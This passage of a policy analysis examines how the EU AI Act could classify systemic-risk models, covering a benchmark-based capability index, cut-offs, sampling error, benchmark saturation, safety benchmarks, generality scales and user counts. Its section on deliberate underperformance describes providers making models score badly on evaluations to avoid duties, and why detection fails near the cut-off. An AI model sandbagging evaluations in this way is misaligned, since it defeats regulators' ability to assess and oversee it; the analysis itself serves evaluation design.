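| MMLU-Pro | Answer questions in 14 subjects, with ten options each | 12,000 questions |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer very hard science questions | 198 questions |
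| MATH-level-5 | Solve the hardest problems from a set of school mathematics competitions | 1,324 problems |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 164 problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in open-source Python software | 500 problems, of which the authors would use 50 |
| MLE-bench Lite | Build machine-learning models for data-science competitions | 22 competitions |

SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench Lite test models as agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools. Under the proposal, the basket should include at least one such benchmark, but the worked example uses only the first four benchmarks. The published formula therefore doesn't measure the autonomy that Annex XIII mentions.

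### From four scores to one

The proposed index combines the scores using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method for summarising many measurements in a few numbers. PCA starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

With only two benchmarks, you could plot each model as a dot, with its mathematics score on one axis and its programming score on the other. Models that are good at one are usually good at the other, so the dots form a long, narrow cloud. PCA finds the long axis of this cloud, called the first principal component. A model's position along that axis is the single number that preserves as much as possible of the differences between models. The second component runs at right angles to the first and captures differences that the first misses, such as a model being unusually good at mathematics for its general level. The same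 method works with four benchmarks.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Calculate each benchmark's mean and spread across all the models in the table.
2. Subtract the mean from every score and divide by the spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores doesn't dominate.
3. Run PCA on the result and note each benchmark's weight in the first component.
4. For each model, multiply every adjusted score by its benchmark's weight and add up the results.

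The means, spreads and weights stay fixed until the next update, so the calculation reduces to one line:

index = (3.27 × GPQA-diamond) + (2.60 × MMLU-Pro) + (2.30 × MATH-level-5) + (1.98 × HumanEval) − 5.25

The index uses scores expressed as fractions, so 73.5% becomes 0.735. An index of zero corresponds to the average of the 33 models in the table, and perfect scores on all four benchmarks would give 4.90. A one-point gain on GPQA-diamond raises the index most because the models' scores varied least on that benchmark. After adjustment for the spread of scores, the four benchmarks count almost equally, with shares between 23% and 26%.

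Because the shares are so similar, Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simplified version in which the benchmarks get equal weights or weights the regulator chooses. They recommend it if the regulator wants something easy to explain. Using it would make very little difference, since the same nine models equal or beat GPT-4o on both the full index and a plain average of the four scores.

### A cut-off set by a reference model

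The cut-off is the index of a model that the regulator considers to be on the border of the class. In their example, the authors use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It scored 0.439 on GPQA-diamond, 0.735 on MMLU-Pro, 0.476 on MATH-level-5 and 0.902 on HumanEval:

(3.27 × 0.439) + (2.60 × 0.735) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

The published figure is 0.993. The small difference arises because the printed formula uses rounded weights.

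| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.792 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.827 |
| GPT-4o (cut-off) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.523 |
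| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.658 |

The paper describes GPT-4o as an arbitrary choice of reference model that suits February 2025, when the data were collected, and OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic choices by July 2025. The choice of reference model affects which models qualify far more than the weights do. Nine of the 33 models qualify when GPT-4o is the reference, including GPT-4o itself, but only two qualify when o1-preview is.

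PCA can't set the cut-off. According to the study, the cut-off should separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest model outside that group, so someone has to decide first which models are in the group. That decision is most of what the Act's definition requires. Once someone has made it for a few familiar models, the index can apply it consistently to every new one.

### A near miss and sampling error

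Mistral Large misses the cut-off by 0.051. Each additional correct answer on GPQA-diamond adds 3.27 ÷ 198, or about 0.017, so the model would need four more to reach the cut-off.

That is well within sampling error, the variation that comes from testing a model on a limited number of questions. For a model that gets 44% of 198 questions right, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions. Epoch AI keeps the standard error of its GPQA results to around 2–3% by using large samples. Even an error of two points would move the index by 0.065, more than the gap.

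The whole index has a standard error of about 0.13 when the sampling errors of the other three benchmarks are included. The data therefore don't establish that Mistral Large was less capable than GPT-4o, yet under a strict cut-off only one of the two providers would have the extra duties.

The proposal recommends averaging several runs on GPQA-diamond. This reduces the effect of chance on a model's answers, but the score still depends partly on which 198 questions the benchmark happens to contain. The proposal has no margin for close cases, but the regulator could give a second, longer test to models within, say, 0.25 of the cut-off.

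### Where the index and training compute disagree

The index would reverse the result of the compute presumption for two well-known models. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the threshold compute but falls below the GPT-4o cut-off. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the threshold compute and is well above the cut-off.

DeepSeek-V3 leads by 1.30 points on the index. About 0.63 of this comes from GPQA-diamond and 0.48 from MATH-level-5, while the two models are fairly close on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval. Its advantage therefore comes mainly from hard science and mathematics questions, where better training methods can make up for less compute.

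This is the best argument for such an index. Meta could use it as evidence for a rebuttal, and the AI Office could use it to identify a model that the presumption misses. But if o1-preview set the cut-off, neither model would qualify, and the index would give the same result as the presumption for DeepSeek-V3.

Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, before several of the models that outrank it in the table. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is compared with others at the time of notification, so Meta's model would have been measured against weaker competitors than the table shows.

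### The three-step screen

Hobbhahn and colleagues don't want every provider to run all six benchmarks. They suggest stopping early if a model is clearly not capable enough:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is presumed not to have high-impact capabilities, and testing ends.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. Testing ends if the model scores below 40% on the first or 45% on the second.
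3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the index.

The percentages are only illustrative. Of the 33 models in the study, the first step removes 19. The second removes Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus, which leaves 11 models for the full calculation. Nine of these reach the cut-off, all but Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro. In this sample, the screen saves a lot of testing and excludes no model that the index would have included.

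It could do so in other cases, because strong results elsewhere can make up for a weak one in the index but not in the screen. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 73.9% on MMLU-Pro and 2.525 on the index. If it had scored 64% on MMLU-Pro, its index would still have been about 2.27, far above the cut-off, but the screen would have ended its assessment at the first step. A model that excels at mathematics and programming but is weak on general knowledge would be most at risk of being screened out this way.

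A faulty test can also end the process. DeepSeek-R1's score of 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have stopped it at the first step, although something is known to have gone wrong in the test.

### Running the tests

If providers test their own models, they all need to do it the same way. For the four question-and-answer benchmarks, the paper recommends asking the model to reason step by step, giving it no worked examples, and setting its temperature to 1. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. Providers would run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs for each of the others.

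The paper's own scores don't seem to follow this protocol fully. Apart from two figures that look like estimates, every GPQA-diamond score in its table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198, which suggests single runs.

The protocol also does not specify how much text a model can write before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 got its very low score because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. A usable protocol would have to set this limit or require providers to test at the highest setting they sell.

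For the agent benchmarks, the model would get three tools, for running commands, running Python programs and editing code. Hobbhahn and colleagues want to measure differences between models rather than each model's maximum, so they don't ask for the best possible set-up. This works if a modest set-up holds every model back equally. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly after an upgrade of its tools, environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch now includes editing tools in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so a test with only one format might favour some developers' models.

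MLE-bench Lite would be hard to fit within the proposal's own cost limits. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page recommends at least three 24-hour runs per competition. For 22 competitions, that is at least 1,584 hours of computing, or 66 days on one machine. A provider could spread the work over many machines but would still have to pay for them.

The regulator could make the tests easier to repeat by publishing ready-made versions in Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK government that already covers most of the benchmarks in the basket.

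### Deliberate underperformance

A provider that wants to avoid the extra duties has a reason to make its model score badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways it could do this. It could train the model to perform worse, either on everything or only on the benchmark where a low score would reduce the index most. It could also leave the model unchanged and test it badly, for example with poor tools.

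The proposal would forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower a score, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the method the provider said it used, the regulator's result would count. It would also rely on reputation to deter cheating, because customers may take a low score to mean a poor model.

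These measures would probably catch crude cheating by a leading developer, but they are much weaker near the cut-off. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has an index of 1.108, so about seven more wrong answers on GPQA-diamond would have put it just below GPT-4o. The standard error is also seven questions, so statistical analysis of the score could hardly distinguish cheating from bad luck, and a rerun might not produce a "substantially better" result.

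Concern for reputation gives developers a reason to score well only on benchmarks that customers still look at. A developer that no longer advertises its MMLU-Pro score loses little by doing badly on it, and under the three-step screen a poor score is enough to end the assessment.

### How strong the evidence is

The paper describes its data as a proof of concept with "many known failures". The first component explains 69% of the variance in the four benchmarks, the second 18% and the third 6%. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, each component would explain 25%. A figure of 69% corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.6 between benchmarks, so they share a common factor, but it leaves almost a third of the variance unexplained.

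Some of that data is plainly wrong. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is 4.5 points below V3, its own starting point. The study acknowledges this case and warns that there may be others, which there are:

- QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scores 1.5% on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing among four options would give 25%.
- Llama 2 13B scores zero on three of the four benchmarks.
- Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, scores 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview.

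Scores below chance usually point to a problem with the test. As Epoch AI explains, a model that gives its answer in the wrong format receives no points, even if the answer is right.

These three models and DeepSeek-R1 are so far from the average that they account for about 41% of the variance in the 33 index scores. They strongly influence the weights and the 69% figure. Without them, the first component might explain more or less than it does now, but the study doesn't report that calculation. A regulator would need to clean the data before using the formula.

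Hobbhahn and colleagues also tested whether altering the data changes the ranking. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models keep their order. Tau is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs reverse their order as keep it. The 33 models form 528 pairs.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points on each score | 0.966 | 9 |
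| Random noise of 5 points | 0.913 | 23 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.818 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 | 31 to 53 |

For the largest amount of noise, the study reports both 0.7208 and 0.8182. Only the second corresponds to a whole number of pairs, so it is probably the intended value. Removing models at random had even less effect, with an average tau of 0.993 after ten were removed and 0.813 after 30.

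The ranking is therefore stable, but the paper's conclusion that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes goes too far, because the legal test depends on which side of the cut-off a model is on. Noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark typically moves a model's index by about 0.13. If the cut-off stayed at 0.993, this noise would give Mistral Large roughly a one-in-three chance of passing it, even though only nine of 528 pairs of models swapped order in the paper's test. Tau does not capture this risk because it averages over all the models, most of which are far from the cut-off.

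A stable ranking also can't establish that the index measures the right thing. Four tests with the same bias would produce a stable but biased ranking. Scores can also rise together because developers train for all the benchmarks at once. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that structural and predictive tests of validity disagreed about economic benchmarks for leading models, so a strong common factor doesn't guarantee that scores predict performance elsewhere. The JRC would have to test its index against something outside the basket, such as how well models do in real work or how much they help an attacker.

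### The benchmarks in late 2026

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the cut-offs and the testing instructions every six months. Each review would remove saturated benchmarks, add new ones and normally raise the cut-off, which would take some older models out of the class. Two updates would have been due in the year after publication, but neither was made, and the basket is now badly out of date.

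SWE-bench Verified has fared worst. OpenAI, which produced the Verified version in 2024, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores and urged other developers to do the same. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed to solve and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, for example because a program didn't use a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

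That makes about 82 defective problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If the other problems are sound and no model could solve the defective ones legitimately, the highest legitimate score is about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The proposed 50-problem subset comes from the same set, so it would have the same weaknesses.

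Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists top scores of 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% as of 1 September 2026. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated, so it has stopped running it on new models. Artificial Analysis lists a top score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra.

Two older tests, one in mathematics and one in programming, showed signs of saturation before the study came out. *MathArena* (2025) described MATH, the source of MATH-level-5, as largely saturated in May 2025. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves thought it plausible that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models by then. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* page lists a best result on MLE-bench Lite of 90.91%, or 20 of 22 competitions, for a system that combines four models.

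The study's own saturation rule produces a surprising result when applied to these figures.

| Benchmark | Best scores found | Within one point of 100%? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8%, 89.5%, 89.5% | No |
| GPQA-diamond | 95.45%, 95.20%, 94.70% | No |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2% in the study's data from early 2025 | Not then |
| HumanEval | 97.0%, 95.1%, 93.9% in the same data | Not then |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% when OpenAI withdrew | No |
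| MLE-bench Lite | 90.91% | No |

Under the rule, none of the six benchmarks is demonstrably saturated, though testers have already stopped using some of them. The rule is too strict for GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions, because one percentage point allows a model only one wrong answer. If a few questions have wrong or disputed answers, three models will never get that close. Under the proposal, the regulator can lower the ceiling to allow for such errors, and a ceiling of 95.5% would make GPQA-diamond saturated on Vals AI's figures. But the regulator would first have to find out how many questions are faulty.

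The rule also can't detect contamination, so it would have kept SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark can be far from its ceiling and still measure mainly what a model has memorised. The three MMLU-Pro figures don't describe today's leading models. They all belong to models from 2025, probably because testers have stopped running the benchmark on newer ones.

A better rule would depend on whether a benchmark can still separate the models that the regulator has to compare. GPQA-diamond can't separate the top models. Vals AI's three best scores differ by 0.75 percentage points, or about 0.025 on the index, while the standard error at that level is about 1.5 points. The benchmark may still help identify models that are far behind, which is useful early in a screen but not for deciding which models are at the frontier.

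### Two related methods

The idea behind the index comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which applied PCA to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on a broader set of benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite the 97% figure in support of their method. The first three components in their own analysis explain 93%, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the first three of four components always explain at least 75%.

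Ruan and colleagues also had a different aim, which was to predict how models would do on harder tasks. They forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent quite precisely from the scores of weaker models. Within a model family, the first component also rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. This supports the view that a common factor measures something real. But they warn that the analysis depends heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks, and their main data covered models without the additional training that turns them into assistants. Their results therefore can't validate an index built from 33 other models and four benchmarks.

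The Epoch Capabilities Index takes another approach, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. Besides giving every model a capability, it gives every benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty should score about 73%. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the actual scores.

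The main advantage of Epoch's method for a regulator is that models don't all need to be tested on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible combinations. A harder benchmark can replace an old one, and scores stay on the same scale as long as enough models have been tested on both. If the JRC changed its basket of benchmarks, it would have to calculate new weights, and scores from before and after the change wouldn't be comparable. Epoch's method is therefore the better starting point for a test that has to keep up with the frontier.

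Epoch's scale is harder for a provider to apply, though. A company can calculate its result under the JRC formula from four numbers in a minute, whereas a place on Epoch's scale also depends on everyone else's results. Ho and colleagues also accept that a single number is a simplification. In their data, Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified and worse than expected on a test involving images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

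Google DeepMind, which develops leading models, paid for the work by Ho and colleagues, and two of the five authors work there. The code is public, so the Commission could run the method on its own test results and avoid depending on a company it supervises.

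## Safety benchmarks, generality scales and user numbers as further indicators

The capability index measures how well a model solves problems, but not how readily it does harm, how broad its abilities are or how many people use it. Three other studies in the JRC's collection suggest ways to measure these, none of which the Commission has adopted.

### A dual trigger for capability and harmful tendencies

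*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Such a model might score moderately on general tests yet help someone carry out a cyberattack. Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the proposal for the capability index, recommends a dual trigger based on both a model's general capabilities and its harmful tendencies.

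Safety benchmarks would measure the tendencies. If a model helps with 120 out of 1,000 requests for help with dangerous or illegal acts, its failure rate is 12%. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, works roughly like this for 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts private so that developers can't train for them. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time.

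Thorough safety testing is expensive, so the study proposes two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes a cheap capability test, along with quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control, for example in simulated chats with users. Testing normally ends if the model is below a minimum capability level and raises no red flags.
2. Models above that level take harder tests for specific risks, such as cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. So do models meant for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis, whatever their general capability.

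An expert group would set the minimum level and decide what counts as a red flag.

This order of testing partly defeats the purpose of the proposal. The first tier has no test for cyber offence or CBRN risks, so a model with middling general ability that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems would normally never reach the tests that could reveal this skill. Including a short set of cyber and biology questions in the first tier would reduce this problem without adding much testing. The exception for sensitive fields doesn't help much, because the provider of a general-purpose model often can't know where customers will use it.

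### How mature the safety benchmarks are

| Risk | Example in the study | What it measures | Maturity, according to Vanschoren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Meta's CyberSecEval | Offensive skills, and how easily attackers can trick the model | Quite mature |
| CBRN | RAND's work on biological knowledge | What a model knows about biology | Several efforts under way |
| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI's MakeMePay | Whether a model can talk another AI into sending it money | Early |
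| Loss of control | METR's time horizon | How long a task a model can complete on its own | Early |

Some of these tests measure ability rather than tendency. A model that can work alone for ten hours isn't necessarily inclined to escape human control. The study also lists TruthfulQA under manipulation, although that benchmark tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature and leave many risks uncovered. One survey found 144 safety evaluations, but many cover a single narrow issue, and many include AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Fixed tests may also miss complex or unforeseen harms, so Vanschoren wants human experts to probe models as well.

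More combined testing has since become available. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) brings together 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks, sorts them under the Code of Practice's four main risks and reports results for 18 models. Users of its dashboard can choose between average and worst-case results and change how much a model's capability counts. A regulator would have to make those choices before using such ratings to classify models.

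Tendencies are also harder to measure than capabilities. A more capable model does at least as well on a task, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, and both do worse than a model in between. The paper's formula therefore gives a high chance of success only within a band:

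chance of success = A × σ(a × (tendency − lower limit)) × σ(a × (upper limit − tendency))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's method, *a* sets how sharply the chance falls at the edges of the band, and A raises the peak to 100%. In the paper's experiments, tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks, and predictions improved when the researchers combined tendencies with capabilities. But the tendencies the researchers tested were a preference for red over blue, attitudes to risk, extraversion and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge, none of which is among the Code's four risks.

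Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also criticise existing tests for mixing up tendency, ability and refusal. A model that fails to persuade someone to hand over money may be bad at persuasion or may not have tried, and the difference is important for classification under the Act.

### Whether Article 51 covers harmful tendencies

Article 51 probably doesn't allow the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk on harmful tendencies alone. The wording reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes benchmarks as tools for evaluating "high impact capabilities". Harmful behaviour can be evidence of a capability if it takes skill, as breaking into a well-defended test network does. Readily writing insults shows little beyond willingness, since much weaker models can do the same.

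Designation leaves more room to consider a model's tendencies because it also covers an equivalent "impact". But the Annex XIII criteria don't mention tendencies, and Article 3(65) still requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission might add tendencies to the Annex by delegated act, but it couldn't change the definition that way.

It's also unclear whether a model would have to meet both triggers or only one, because Vanschoren would classify models on a "combination" of capabilities and harmful tendencies. If both are required, a frontier model could leave the class by refusing dangerous requests in tests. That would contradict the Commission's guidelines, under which safeguards are no reason to leave. If either is enough, models far from the frontier would enter the class, which seems to be the study's aim but isn't allowed by the definition.

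Safety benchmarks would be easier to defend as supporting evidence. If a model is close to the most advanced ones and the Commission is unsure whether to designate it, strong results on a test of cyber offence would be a good reason to do so. A low failure rate on a safety benchmark shouldn't count against designation, because it may reflect safeguards that users can get around.

### What makes a model general-purpose

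Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model, and the European Commission's main test for whether a model is general-purpose is 10^23 FLOP plus language, text-to-image or text-to-video output. According to Orrick, the draft proposed 10^22 FLOP as an example and would have treated models above that threshold as general-purpose unless their providers showed otherwise. The final version raised the figure tenfold and made it only "an indicative criterion".

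The change matters most for small models. By the usual approximation, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after about 16.7 trillion training tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × 1 billion × 16.7 trillion ≈ 10^23 FLOP

Training the same model on two trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is above the draft's threshold but well below the final one, even though Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission can still find such a model to be general-purpose based on what it can do.

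Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose measuring that directly. They start from 14 cognitive abilities and choose four domains that they consider most relevant:

- attention and search, such as finding the relevant facts in a long text;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as working out a rule from examples;
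- quantitative and logical reasoning.

### How ADeLe measures ability

To measure these abilities, the study uses Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), a procedure that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It works as follows:

1. Researchers write a scale for each ability, from 0 for questions that don't need it to 5 and above for the most demanding.
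2. A language model rates each question on every scale. GPT-4o has rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way.
3. The model under test answers the questions.
4. For each ability, the researchers group the answers by level and leave out questions that demand more of some other ability.
5. They fit a curve to the success rates. The model's ability is the level at which it would get half the questions right.

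In one example question, a logic puzzle, every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. The model has to work out how A relates to E, and the answer is that nothing definite follows. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds. Rating questions is partly a matter of judgement, but GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people agreed on.

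An ability score doesn't depend on the mix of questions in the way an ordinary average does. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the selected questions on natural science correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would push its average below 40%, but its success rate at each level of difficulty would be the same, and so would its ability. An ability score also doesn't depend on how other models perform, unlike a score on Epoch's index.

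### From four scores to a decision

A regulator could average the domain scores. If a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 2, the ordinary average is 4.25, the geometric mean is 3.98 and the harmonic mean is 3.64. The last two are lower because they give more weight to the weak result. Another option is to require a minimum score in, say, three domains out of four. For the 15 models in the study, the cut-off matters much more than the choice of average, which makes little difference because their scores are fairly even across domains.

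| Model | Average ability | General-purpose at 3.5? | General-purpose at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |

Eight of the 15 models pass with a cut-off of 3.5, and four pass with 4.0. Burden and colleagues don't prescribe a cut-off, but they speak favourably of 4.0 because it seems to include the models that experts would consider truly general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. In their own results, however, GPT-4o scores just below 4.0.

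A cut-off of 4.0 would also have the absurd legal result that Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be a general-purpose model. Meta would then have none of the Chapter V duties for it, although the model's training compute was nearly four times the threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities. Even 3.5 looks too high, because GPT-3.5 Turbo could write, translate, summarise and program, which fits the Act's "wide range of distinct tasks" fairly well.

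A level on the scale doesn't yet correspond to what the Act calls performing "competently". Burden and colleagues propose to fix this by calibrating the levels on people, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. Checking level 5 directly would take around 100,000 participants, so they suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating. A cut-off of 4.0 on such a scale would require far more than competence, because a model would have to solve half of the questions that only one person in 10,000 can solve.

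The current questions also cover only text, so image and video generators would need a separate set. The study's protocol excludes models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks, which would probably rule out the protein model ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues consider the Act ambiguous on whether biological models are general enough, and under a test of this kind the answer would depend mainly on which domains its designers chose.

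Compute remains the more practical first test because a provider can estimate it before the model exists. ADeLe would be most useful for exceptions, such as a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP whose provider says the model can do only a few things.

### Counting the people who use a model

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* as the number of people who interact with a model directly. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers who send requests through an API. People who only read an article the chatbot wrote are not counted, because otherwise every internet user might count as a user of every major model.

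Companies that make a model available would report three monthly figures: registered users, IP addresses for services that don't require registration, and API customers. People who try the model only once wouldn't count. The study rejects public figures such as downloads and internet searches because they don't show how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. It also rejects surveys, because people may know that they use ChatGPT but not which model it runs on.

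Suppose a developer's chatbot has 1.2 million users, and 4,000 customers use the same model through an API, including one whose app has 900,000 users. The developer's own figures would miss most of the app's users, so the app's operator has to report too, for a total of 2,104,000. If 300,000 people use both the chatbot and the app, the total counts them twice, and the correct figure is 1,804,000. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect, but here it would put the model over a threshold of two million.

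Their tentative thresholds are:

- **For reporting:** thousands of users across all the models a company offers, which they expect would require reports from hundreds of companies.
- **For treating reach as relevant to systemic risk:** millions of users of one model.

They can't be more precise because few companies publish user numbers for the EU, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing the thresholds. The Act's presumption of high market impact starts at 10,000 business users, while the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets its threshold for very large platforms at 45 million monthly users, as Hacker and colleagues note.

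The reporting duty may lack a legal basis, a question the study leaves open. It would fall on cloud companies and app operators as well as developers, and many of them aren't providers of the model under the Act. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, whose developers don't know how many people use copies that other companies run.

### Risk from wide use

Röttger and colleagues argue that wide use creates risks that don't require frontier capabilities. A chatbot may favour one political view, reinforce stereotypes or repeat false information. If it changes the opinion of one user in 200, it affects 100 people out of 20,000 users and 100,000 out of 20 million. They consider such harms less severe than a biological attack but "almost certainly materialising right now". Widely used models plausibly have some such influence, but the study gives examples of it rather than measurements.

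The Act's recitals support taking reach into account. Recital 110, for example, states that systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach". But Article 3(65), which, unlike the recitals, is binding, ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. If Hacker and colleagues read it correctly, bias that is about as bad in old models as in new ones doesn't count as a systemic risk, however many people it affects.

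Article 3(65) also requires a significant impact on the EU market. Hacker and colleagues would interpret "market" broadly, to include fundamental rights, because the Act protects those rights and EU law shapes the market around them. They concede that the wording isn't conclusive. On a narrow economic reading, it would be hard to show that a chatbot's political bias meets the requirement.

Even if having many users were enough for a model to be designated, designation might add little for some of the most widely used models. Under Recital 118, when a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, complying with the Digital Services Act normally counts as complying with the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover.

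User numbers also change quickly. The study proposes reassessing models' status regularly, for example each month, but providers can't request a reassessment until six months after designation. By then, most of the old model's users could have moved to a new version of the chatbot.

### Readiness, cost and legal fit

| | Safety benchmarks | ADeLe | User numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Usable for cyber offence, early for manipulation and loss of control | Works for text, but lacks human calibration and a sensible cut-off | Most companies probably have the data, but no reporting system exists |
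| Cost | High, because testing needs specialists in fields such as biology | Moderate for each model, with a large extra cost for calibration | Low for each company, but hundreds would report |
| Fit with the Act | Supporting evidence of capability and risk | Good for the definition of a general-purpose model | Good for Annex XIII, doubtful as the sole ground for designation |

User numbers would be the easiest indicator to introduce, since Annex XIII already requires the Commission to consider them. The Commission could begin by asking the largest developers for their figures and set up the wider reporting system later. Safety benchmarks need the most work but could reveal dangers that user numbers and general test scores miss.

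ADeLe could also help with the capability test itself. Its scale doesn't change when new models come out, so the AI Office could use it to record the level of the most advanced models and measure how far behind another model is. ADeLe would need harder questions first, because OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, already averaged 5.33, and the scales group everything from level 5 up together.

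## How the Code of Practice uses capability evaluations

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out what signatories do about models that are already in the systemic-risk class. The chapter's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and the Code doesn't decide which models qualify. When the final text came out in July 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models it was meant for.

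*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for meeting the Article 55 duties. A signatory identifies and analyses the systemic risks of its model and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it reduces them and repeats the process. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a provider complies with the Act.

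The evaluations come too late to help with a first classification. The hypothetical company that notifies the Commission on 15 March 2027 would have to finalise its safety framework, the document describing how it manages systemic risks, by 12 April. It would not need full evaluation results until shortly before release, which could be months later. The results could still show whether an earlier forecast of the model's capabilities was right.

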